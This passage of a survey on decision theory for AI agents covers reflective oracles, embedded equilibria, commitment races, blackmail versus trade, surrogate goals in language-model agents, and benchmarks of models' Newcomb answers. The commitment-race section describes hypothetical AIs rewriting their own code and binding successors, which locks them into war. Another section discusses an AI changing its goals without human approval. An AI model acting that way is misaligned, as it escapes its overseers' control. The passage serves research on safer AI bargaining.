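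A player with two moves can use the oracle to choose between them without simulating anyone. Let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the expected utilities of moves 1 and 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than ½. It is greater exactly when move 1 is better.

In Matching Pennies, let move 1 be heads, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. If the player who wants to match plays heads with probability *p* and the other plays heads with probability *q*, the expression equals *q* for the matcher and 1 − *p* for the other player. The matcher plays heads if *q* is above ½, and the other player plays heads if *p* is below ½. If *p* were above ½, the other player would always choose tails, so the matcher would too, and *p* would be 0, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning rules out every combination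 except *p* = *q* = ½, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for any Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads to it. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach.

The players in this model use causal decision theory (CDT), so they calculate *u*₁ and *u*₀ by changing their own move while holding the others' moves fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, or ⅓ more once we scale the payoffs to between 0 and 1. If move 1 is defecting, the expression is always (⅓ + 1) / 2 = ⅔, so both players defect, even if they are identical. The oracle lets players predict one another consistently but doesn't help them cooperate.

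### How the oracle supplies a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to give the first formal solution to the grain of truth problem for a large class of strategies. The class contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes all computable strategies. Because the oracle can answer questions about programs that use it, the class also contains best responses to mixtures of its own strategies.

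They also proved that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. An ordinary program can approximate such an oracle with an endless series of guesses that settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

A player who doesn't know the rules of the game may believe that an unfamiliar move could cause permanent disaster, and so never try it and never find out that it was safe. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game.

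*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (August 2025), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, acknowledges that the earlier work never fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper states and proves one for players who know the game and maximise expected utility without Thompson sampling. It constructs a prior within the class that gives some weight to every strategy in it, and shows that players with this prior meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. All of its results hold for limit-computable strategies.

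Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class lacks the third of his properties. One strategy in the class goes through a list of all programs and, in round *t*, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what program *t* would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so this strategy would make a different move from each of them in at least one round.

Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because it requires adjusting payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, and a countable class of games can't include all the adjusted games. The oracle can also make heads and tails worth exactly the same, by assigning the probability left over from programs that never finish. The players therefore randomise as the equilibrium requires, although their own reasoning doesn't require it.

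The most doubtful assumption is that everyone consults the same oracle. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this is hard to justify for people in general, and suggests more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Even with this assumption, the result supports Nash equilibrium instead of replacing it. Players who care only about the current round of a Prisoner's Dilemma will still defect, however well they predict each other.

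### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the best course of action. AIXI itself isn't computable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment containing another AIXI. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version that predicts its own actions. Their arguments required its hypotheses about itself to include its actual strategy, but they didn't construct a class of hypotheses for which this holds. The August 2025 paper uses a reflective oracle to construct one.

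Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Google researchers published in November 2025, removes this separation. It describes agents whose hypotheses each cover a whole "universe", including the agent itself. When such an agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, which can change what it expects other agents to do.

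The paper illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players care only about the current round. Each player assigns probability *α* to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's strategy being drawn independently from some prior. Both players use the same deterministic rule, so they always make the same move, but they don't know this at the start.

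Each round in which they both defect makes it more likely that they are copies, since copies always match and independent players might not. If *m* is the probability that an independent player would have defected in every round so far, the probability of a copy becomes

*α* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*m*)

As before, cooperating has to raise the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points to be worthwhile. An evidential reasoner expects a copy to do whatever it does, and expects an independent player to be unaffected. It therefore cooperates once it is more than 50 per cent sure that it is playing a copy. Here is how this could go if *α* is 0.2, with invented values for *m*:

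| Rounds of mutual defection so far | *m* | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both players cooperate, and each further match makes them more confident. But if they had thought 30 per cent of independent players defect forever, *m* would never have fallen below 0.3, and they would have kept defecting. So whether such agents cooperate can depend entirely on their prior. The paper argues for a high *α* on the grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

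### Dependency and embedded equilibria

Once evidential reasoners are sure they will cooperate, they again face the problem of evaluating an act with probability zero. Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibria* avoid this problem. Spohn considers a sequence of probability distributions over the players' joint moves. Each distribution gives every move some probability, and the sequence converges to the distribution that describes what the players actually do. This limiting distribution is an equilibrium if every move that has positive probability in it is at least as good as the alternatives, judged by the limits of the conditional probabilities in the sequence.

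Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players cooperate with probability 1 − *δ* and both defect with probability *δ*. We can give the two mismatched outcomes a much smaller probability that vanishes faster than *δ*. If you defect, your opponent almost certainly defects too, so you expect a payoff of about 1, compared with about 2 if you cooperate. As *δ* approaches zero, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, and cooperating remains the better choice.

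The result depends on which series we use. If each player instead defects independently with probability *δ*, the series still ends in certain cooperation, but a player who defects should now expect the other to cooperate. Defecting is then worth almost 3, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds two kinds of equilibrium on Spohn's idea. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is an evidential best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. They may still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also use a shared distribution over possible combinations of strategies to evaluate the moves they don't make. Two agents known to be copies, for example, can only have matching strategies. If the agents' strategies are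 independent under the shared distribution, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* is a different concept, in which a common device sends each player a private signal. A player deciding whether to follow her signal assumes that the others will follow theirs whatever she does, so she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The paper proves that its agents eventually play something close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, under these assumptions:

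- Every player sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent's prior gives positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent's own strategy.
- Each agent gives every finite history and every possible move a probability above zero.
- Each agent plays an exact evidential best response to its beliefs.

The agents must also all have the same beliefs to converge to an embedded equilibrium. The assumption about the actual universe is a harder form of the grain of truth problem, because changing an agent's prior can change its strategy and therefore the universe it needs to predict. The paper proves that suitable priors exist, using both reflective oracles and a new device that serves a similar purpose.

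Outside repeated games of this kind, subjective embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing. If agents are unsure of the rewards, any set of deterministic strategies forms such an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent might be convinced that any change to its strategy would be catastrophic, and so never try one and find out that it was wrong. The same is true of the corresponding subjective version of Nash equilibrium, so the problem isn't specific to evidential reasoning.

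### Why these agents reason evidentially

The paper could have used an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), with the same hypotheses. This agent would update its beliefs about the universe on its observations, but not on the act it is considering. It would therefore defect even against an agent it knew to be its copy.

The paper chooses the evidential version for two reasons. It makes cooperation possible where CDT doesn't, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The paper sets aside functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise in this setting and less closely related to such models. Neither reason would persuade a causal theorist, who can accept that similar agents behave similarly, and even that simplicity makes this likely in advance, but deny that this gives her a reason to cooperate.

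The paper develops its equilibria through versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where evidential reasoning leads to better outcomes. It describes its agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in, which is close to what David Lewis meant by "managing the news". Like other evidential reasoners, such an agent would pay on receiving the termite letter in XOR Blackmail.

More experience wouldn't correct this. The convergence theorem guarantees that an agent's predictions become accurate, but the paying agent's predictions already are. Over a long series of such letters, it would find its house sound every time it paid, as it expected, and it would keep paying.

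## Does refusing threats work when everyone can commit?

Refusing to pay protects an agent in Counterfactual Blackmail because the researcher predicts the agent before she decides whether to threaten it. The agent doesn't have to predict her. When each side can predict the other, the better predictor sometimes does worse.

### When predicting well is a handicap

A simple case is a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a number, and each gets that many dollars unless the numbers add up to more than 10, in which case both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it predicts very well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this, so its best option is to write 1.

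If the human had known that the agent would write 5 whatever it foresaw, she would have written 5 too, and the agent would have earned $5. Her correct forecast of the agent's answer doesn't show that she is the better predictor, since she bases it on a single fact about the agent, and it is right only because the agent's forecast is right. If the agent predicted poorly, writing 9 would be a gamble.

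The same thing happens in *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher described. The predictor can't simulate the agent. She knows only that it follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate her. The agent simulates her and learns what she predicted. It then treats the prediction as settled, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, so she leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that couldn't simulate her might have won the million.

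Formal versions of the problem suggest that trust matters as well as computing power. Suppose the agent and the predictor both search for proofs about each other. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to show that everything the predictor proves is true, the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it does. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the longer search, the agent can't establish that the predictor's proofs are reliable, so it takes both boxes. Arguably, an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor is right to take both.

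### Racing to commit

If learning about the other side can hurt you, you have a reason to commit before you learn much. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* argues that committing this early could be disastrous. The essay is about agents that choose acts purely for their expected consequences. It describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake.

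The game of Chicken shows why such agents would race. In these payoffs, yours come first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| You keep going | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

As in Schelling's example, a driver who visibly can't stop forces the other to yield, here because yielding loses 1 and crashing loses 100. The driver who yields is the one who learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose, which isn't always the one who commits later. Each driver therefore gains by committing early, before she knows much about the other. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they crash.

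Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Both are respectable rules for fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later the AIs meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

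Suppose two AIs have 12 units of a resource to divide, and the second has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 8 to the first and 4 to the second, which is two-thirds of each one's maximum. If each AI has adopted the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 14 units, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to commit wisely. They would all benefit from waiting, as in the Centipede game, but each does better by moving a little earlier than the others.

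Another objection is that people seldom carry out terrible threats. Kokotajlo thinks AIs may differ, since an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, and others might be able to check that it had. Still, he isn't certain the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad he had no way to hold himself to it.

### Why going updateless doesn't end the race

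An updateless agent can't lose a commitment race by seeing the other side's commitment, because it chose its policy without using that observation. This makes it hard to coerce, but two such agents can still destroy each other.

Suppose each driver thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that the other will back down if she commits to keep going. Committing then has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9, which beats the 0 each would get if both swerved, so both commit. In general, committing looks better than mutual swerving to anyone more than about 95 per cent sure that the other will yield. An ordinary agent that then found out about the other's commitment would swerve and lose 1, but an updateless agent keeps going and loses 100, because it follows the policy that was best under its original beliefs, which was to keep going whatever happened.

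The underlying difficulty is that learning what another agent will do helps you respond well but also lets her steer your response. Just thinking about her can have this effect. If you work out that she would never back down, you will want to yield, and if she can foresee that you would work this out, she has a strong reason not to back down. You might therefore decide to stop thinking and commit at once, based on whatever vague opinions you have so far.

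If you learn everything before deciding which facts to ignore, other agents can still influence that decision through what you learn. Making the decision independent of what you learn means choosing a policy from your prior beliefs again. There are many options between using every observation and using none, but no agreed rule for choosing among them. FDT doesn't supply one either, since an FDT agent with overconfident beliefs about how others will respond can commit just as rashly.

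Yudkowsky rejects this picture of updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because when it learns something, it simply responds as its earlier self would have wanted. Information could hurt it only if another agent punished it for knowing something, and that agent would have to give something up to do so.

Defenders of this view add that the timing of a threat needn't matter. You can give the same response whether the bully committed before or after you thought about her. If she knows this, she gains nothing by committing first.

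That is a good answer for an agent whose original policy was sensible. It helps less if the agent chose its policy without thinking of most of the situations it would meet, or while wrongly convinced that everyone else would back down. The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable agents will form their first beliefs about one another, and nobody has yet observed this process.

### Telling blackmail from trade

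A policy of refusing threats is useful only if the agent can tell threats from ordinary offers. Someone who says "pay me or I'll burn down your shop" and someone who says "pay me or I won't sell you a cake" both offer a choice between paying and going without something. An agent that refused both would be safe from extortion but unable to buy anything.

One proposal distinguishes blackmail from trade by comparing your options with a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened if the other party had left you alone. In blackmail, both options are worse than the baseline, while in trade at least one is no worse. The arsonist leaves you worse off whether or not you pay, but you can decline the baker's offer and be no worse off than before.

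The baseline is hard to choose. Suppose a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child from a pond. If the baseline is what happens when he does nothing, the child drowns, so he is offering a trade. Most people would call it extortion, because they think he ought to save the child anyway. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public. A photographer who offers to sell an adulterous couple their pictures looks like a blackmailer if he followed them, but less so if they happened to walk into his shot. In such cases, people seem to choose the baseline by asking what each party owes the other, and a theory of rational choice can't simply assume an answer to that question.

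An alternative test is whether you would be better off if others knew that you never respond to such proposals. The proposal is blackmail if you would be better off and trade if you would be worse off. The baker would have no reason to bake for someone who never buys, and Parfit's driver would leave someone who never pays stranded in the desert, so both are trading. The researcher with the virus would leave someone known to refuse alone, so she is a blackmailer.

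This test also counts the termite letter as blackmail, even though the sender does no harm to the house, because homeowners who never pay are better off. But it counts a blackmailer who threatens everybody indiscriminately as offering a trade, because refusing is a bad policy against him. That sounds wrong, but the test classifies proposals by whether they are worth refusing, not by whether they are wicked.

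Telling a threat from an offer still depends on a counterfactual that can be hard to judge. The passer-by at the pond is an extortionist if he would have rescued the child for nothing had he thought you couldn't pay, and a trader if he would have walked on. People who want to extract money therefore have an incentive to become callous, so that their threats pass for offers. You could reply that he wouldn't have made himself callous unless he expected it to work on people like you, but then you need to know how he became callous.

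### Yielding most of the time

Disagreements about what is fair may be unavoidable, but they don't have to end badly for both sides every time. Yudkowsky has described a rule for the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If you think an equal split is fair, you could reject every offer below $5. That would give proposers a reason to be fair, but you would get nothing from anyone who offered less.

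Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If she offers you $4 and keeps $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so she gets slightly less than $5 on average. If she offers you $1, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. She does best by offering $5, but you still usually get something if she honestly disagrees with you about what is fair.

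The rule also works in Chicken. With the payoffs above, a fair arrangement would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2 to each driver. Suppose the other driver commits to keep going. If you always yield, she gets 5. If you yield 97 per cent of the time, she gets

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

which is less than the 2 she would have had from the coin. A bully who knows your policy therefore has no reason to bully you. More generally, if a crash costs her *c*, you should yield with a probability just below (*c* + 2)/(*c* + 5). When *c* is 100, this is about 97.1 per cent. When *c* is 10, it is only 80 per cent, because a bully with less to lose needs more discouragement.

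If the bully goes ahead anyway, you lose 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.97 on average. This is much less than the 100 you would lose by always refusing, but more than the 1 you would lose by always yielding. You risk the extra 2.97 to deter her, but your policy can't deter her if she committed before she knew it, or would have bullied you whatever it was.

The two AIs with different ideas of fairness could use the same rule. The second AI thinks it deserves 6 of the 12 units, but the first demands 8. If a failed negotiation leaves both with nothing, the second AI can accept slightly less than 75 per cent of the time, which keeps the first AI's average share just below 6. They would then agree in nearly three-quarters of such cases instead of none.

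The rule requires you to know roughly what the other side stands to gain and lose. If you don't, the rule's defenders recommend refusing outright. The other side must also believe that you will randomise. And in a conflict that could kill millions, even a 3 per cent chance of a crash is alarming.

### Reconsidering a commitment

*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with agents that commit before they have thought of everything. When an open-minded agent discovers a possibility it hadn't imagined, it asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and switches to the policy that would then have been best.

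Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to keep going whatever he does, because she expects him to foresee this and swerve. But he keeps going, and she realizes only then that some opponents are reckless and keep going whatever they predict.

Let *q* be the probability Alice thinks she should have assigned to meeting a reckless opponent. Her expected loss is 10*q* if she always keeps going, and she loses 1 if she swerves when he keeps going, so she should swerve if *q* is above 10 per cent. If she ignored the new possibility that he is reckless, she would crash.

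This makes Alice exploitable. A sane predictor who foresees that she will reconsider can keep going just to make her think of reckless opponents, and she will swerve. Proponents accept this because she would have planned to swerve had she thought of reckless opponents from the beginning. Alice could instead refuse to reconsider whenever reconsidering would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into the opponents who really are reckless. No policy in Alice's game avoids both exploitation and these crashes.

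Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness could restart the race to commit. If agents revise their starting beliefs whenever someone does something unexpectedly crazy, each has a reason to do something crazy first. The proponents' reply seems right about any one agent's choice, but it doesn't remove that incentive.

### Making conflict less harmful

Agents might reduce the damage from failed negotiations instead of trying to prevent every failure. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, published a research agenda about it in April 2026.

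Suppose two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. Normally they would fight. If they had agreed beforehand to simulate the war and accept the result, they could make the same demands and divide the resource according to the simulated outcome, without destroying anything. They don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither gives up any bargaining power.

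People take more risks when failure is less harmful. An AI that expects only a simulated war may demand 70 per cent instead of 60, so the other may refuse to take part. The arrangement could require each AI to make the same demand it would have made if the other had refused. But an AI could meet this condition by demanding 60 per cent in either case, even though it would have demanded only 50 if it had known in advance that the other would refuse. Whether agents should also rule this out is an open question.

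In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to join such an arrangement. Their results assume that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. The first assumption leaves out much of what makes a commitment race dangerous, though the Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need it. The second requires agents to check what a program would have done, which is close to FDT's problem with logical counterfactuals.

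The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an earlier commitment might prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. That is a sensible precaution against misbehaviour, but it could rule out a harmless change in an emergency when the AI can't reach any humans.

### Surrogate goals in language models

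The change of goals the Center has in mind is a *surrogate goal*, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. Suppose Bob lets an AI run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. Bob loses nothing if the AI refuses and she burns the money.

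If the AI cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making the AI slightly more willing to yield to the harmless threat. Alice also has to believe that the AI has the new goal. Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, since Bob may still lose his market.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas. For each scenario they sampled 20 answers and measured how often the model gave in. A successful method would make the model yield to money-burning threats exactly as often as it had originally yielded to ordinary ones, without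 otherwise changing its behaviour.

They compared three main methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 on example answers, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a money-burning threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model answered without knowing that the original threat was harmless to its user.

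Fine-tuning matched the intended responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The ranking changed when Oesterheld and colleagues looked for side effects. They wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and estimated how far each method shifted the model's choices:

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour |
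|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

The three-step procedure does well here because a model that detects no money-burning threat answers the original question. The procedure also had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. But the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus considerably worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often.

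These models are now several generations old. Some initially tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues changed the instructions to correct both tendencies. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that it produced usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

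The models could only give in or refuse, and every harmful threat had an obvious harmless counterpart. A real target might respond to hostile advertisements by running advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, but they had no live opponent, so they don't test whether an extortionist would believe this and switch to the harmless threat.

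## What do learning algorithms and language models do in these problems?

Most of the agents discussed so far follow an explicit theory. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent instead tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favour the acts that have brought the highest rewards. Nobody tells it whether its choice counts as affecting a prediction. What it learns depends on how the predictor responded during training.

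### When the environment responds to the policy

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the environment is in some state, and the state and the agent's act together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extended this model to *Newcomblike decision processes*, where these probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each act in each state. The environment can therefore respond to how likely the agent was to do something as well as to what it did.

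Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, when other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks better. But if a company sells many cars that always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment couldn't reveal this, because it changed how the car drove without changing what other drivers expected.

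Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of the reward from each act in each state, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The average rewards are:

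One box: 10*p*

Two boxes: 10*p* + 5

Over many rounds the learner earns an average of *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But for any *p*, two-boxing pays 5 more on average than one-boxing. If *p* is 0.9, one-boxing pays an average of 9 and two-boxing pays 14. The learner therefore takes two boxes more and more often, and ends up earning 5.

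The same learner would take one box if the predictor reliably predicted each individual act, because its estimates would approach the values EDT assigns. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code may still know the probabilities. Garrabrant's logical inductor similarly learned to two-box because the market couldn't predict when the agent would explore.

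### Policies that learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it sometimes takes is the best one for a learner following that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that its chance of taking an act with a lower estimate shrinks to zero. If some other act were better, the learner would eventually give it a higher estimate and move away from the policy. The learner therefore cannot settle on one-boxing in the version above, even though one-boxing is the best policy.

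A learner that stops exploring can avoid this result. It then needs accurate estimates only for the acts it keeps taking, so it could settle on one-boxing because it never found out that two-boxing pays more.

A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in policy produce only small changes in the environment's response, but the learner may never reach it. Suppose that in Death in Damascus survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0, and that Death knows the probability that the learner will go to each city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. A common type of learner, *ε-greedy*, takes the act with the highest estimated value except on a small share *ε* of rounds. It never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it can't settle on this policy. As *ε* shrinks, Death can predict the learner's choice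 more reliably, and the learner dies on nearly every round.

A *softmax* learner can do better, because it gives acts with similar estimates similar probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability *q*, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5*q* and Damascus is worth 10*q*, so the two are equal when *q* is 2/3. When the learner reduced the randomness in its choices slowly enough, it reliably found this policy, which is again the best one.

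Softmax learners can fail too. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Whenever the learner gets close to that policy, its experience pushes it away, and they proved that it almost surely never settles. They also tested ε-greedy learners on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. The learners kept switching between moves, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that this never ends, but haven't proved it.

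### Planning against a set of environments

One remedy is to assign values to whole policies instead of single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that does this (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It uses a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020.

An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a probability and chooses the policy with the best average result. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can also hold a set of environments to which it gives no probabilities. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case average result across that set. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent plays the second, which pays out with a probability of at least 0.4. When the agent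 observes something, it also records what its policy would have earned in the possibilities that the observation ruled out. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan, which is also the aim of updateless theories.

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent chose a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy *α* read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent's average winnings were therefore

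10 × [*p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*)

which increases with *p* when *α* is above 0.55. Over 1,000 rounds at each level of accuracy, the agent always took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it. With a perfect predictor, this earns $10 a round, compared with $1 for two-boxing.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories here, but they didn't run a causal or evidential agent for comparison. They argue that CDT would take both boxes, and accept that EDT would take one. Their agent also knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to be pessimistic about. Any agent that picked the policy with the highest average reward would have scored the same. The experiment supports choosing policies over choosing acts, but provides little evidence about planning for the worst case.

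Aryal and colleagues did compare agents on a different problem, in which one of two slot machines pays more often but in "risky" worlds can also cost the player 1,000. They measured how much each agent lost compared with one that knew which world it was in. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the median loss was 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that had the right probability, and about 610 for a Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent were risky. But when only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 40, and a Bayesian agent with the right probability lost 0.4.

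### Asking language models about Newcomb's problem

Language models are trained on text that includes much discussion of these problems. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions to test how well models understand Newcomblike problems and which answers they tend to give. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now publishes models' scores on the questions under the name DTBench.

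Of the 537 questions, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. They might ask what EDT recommends in a particular case. A convinced two-boxer could answer all 407 correctly, and random guessing would score 40 per cent. The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that in the 2024 study, models that did better on the capability questions or on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box. The pattern has continued, and the correlation between scores on the capability questions and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's.

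In a check on questions about the same scenario, general ability still predicted a model's attitude after allowing for how well the model understood that scenario. This counts against the explanation that all models lean equally towards EDT and the more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends. But it doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT, because more capable models may also have learned from different text. LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, is a plausible source.

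The label "EDT" is also misleading, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the attitude questions. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the dataset's team looked at questions where Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of these questions and differ on two. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which theory is correct. A model that usually agrees with EDT on this dataset might therefore still refuse to pay after receiving the termite letter.

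Models' answers can also depend on whose opinion they take the question to be about. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the standard wording but only one when told to ignore what philosophers think. Developers have become interested in such answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

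### Telling a model that its opponent is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested which actions models choose rather than which theory they endorse. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, varying X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They collected ten answers for each setting.

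When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Adding a similarity score had very different effects:

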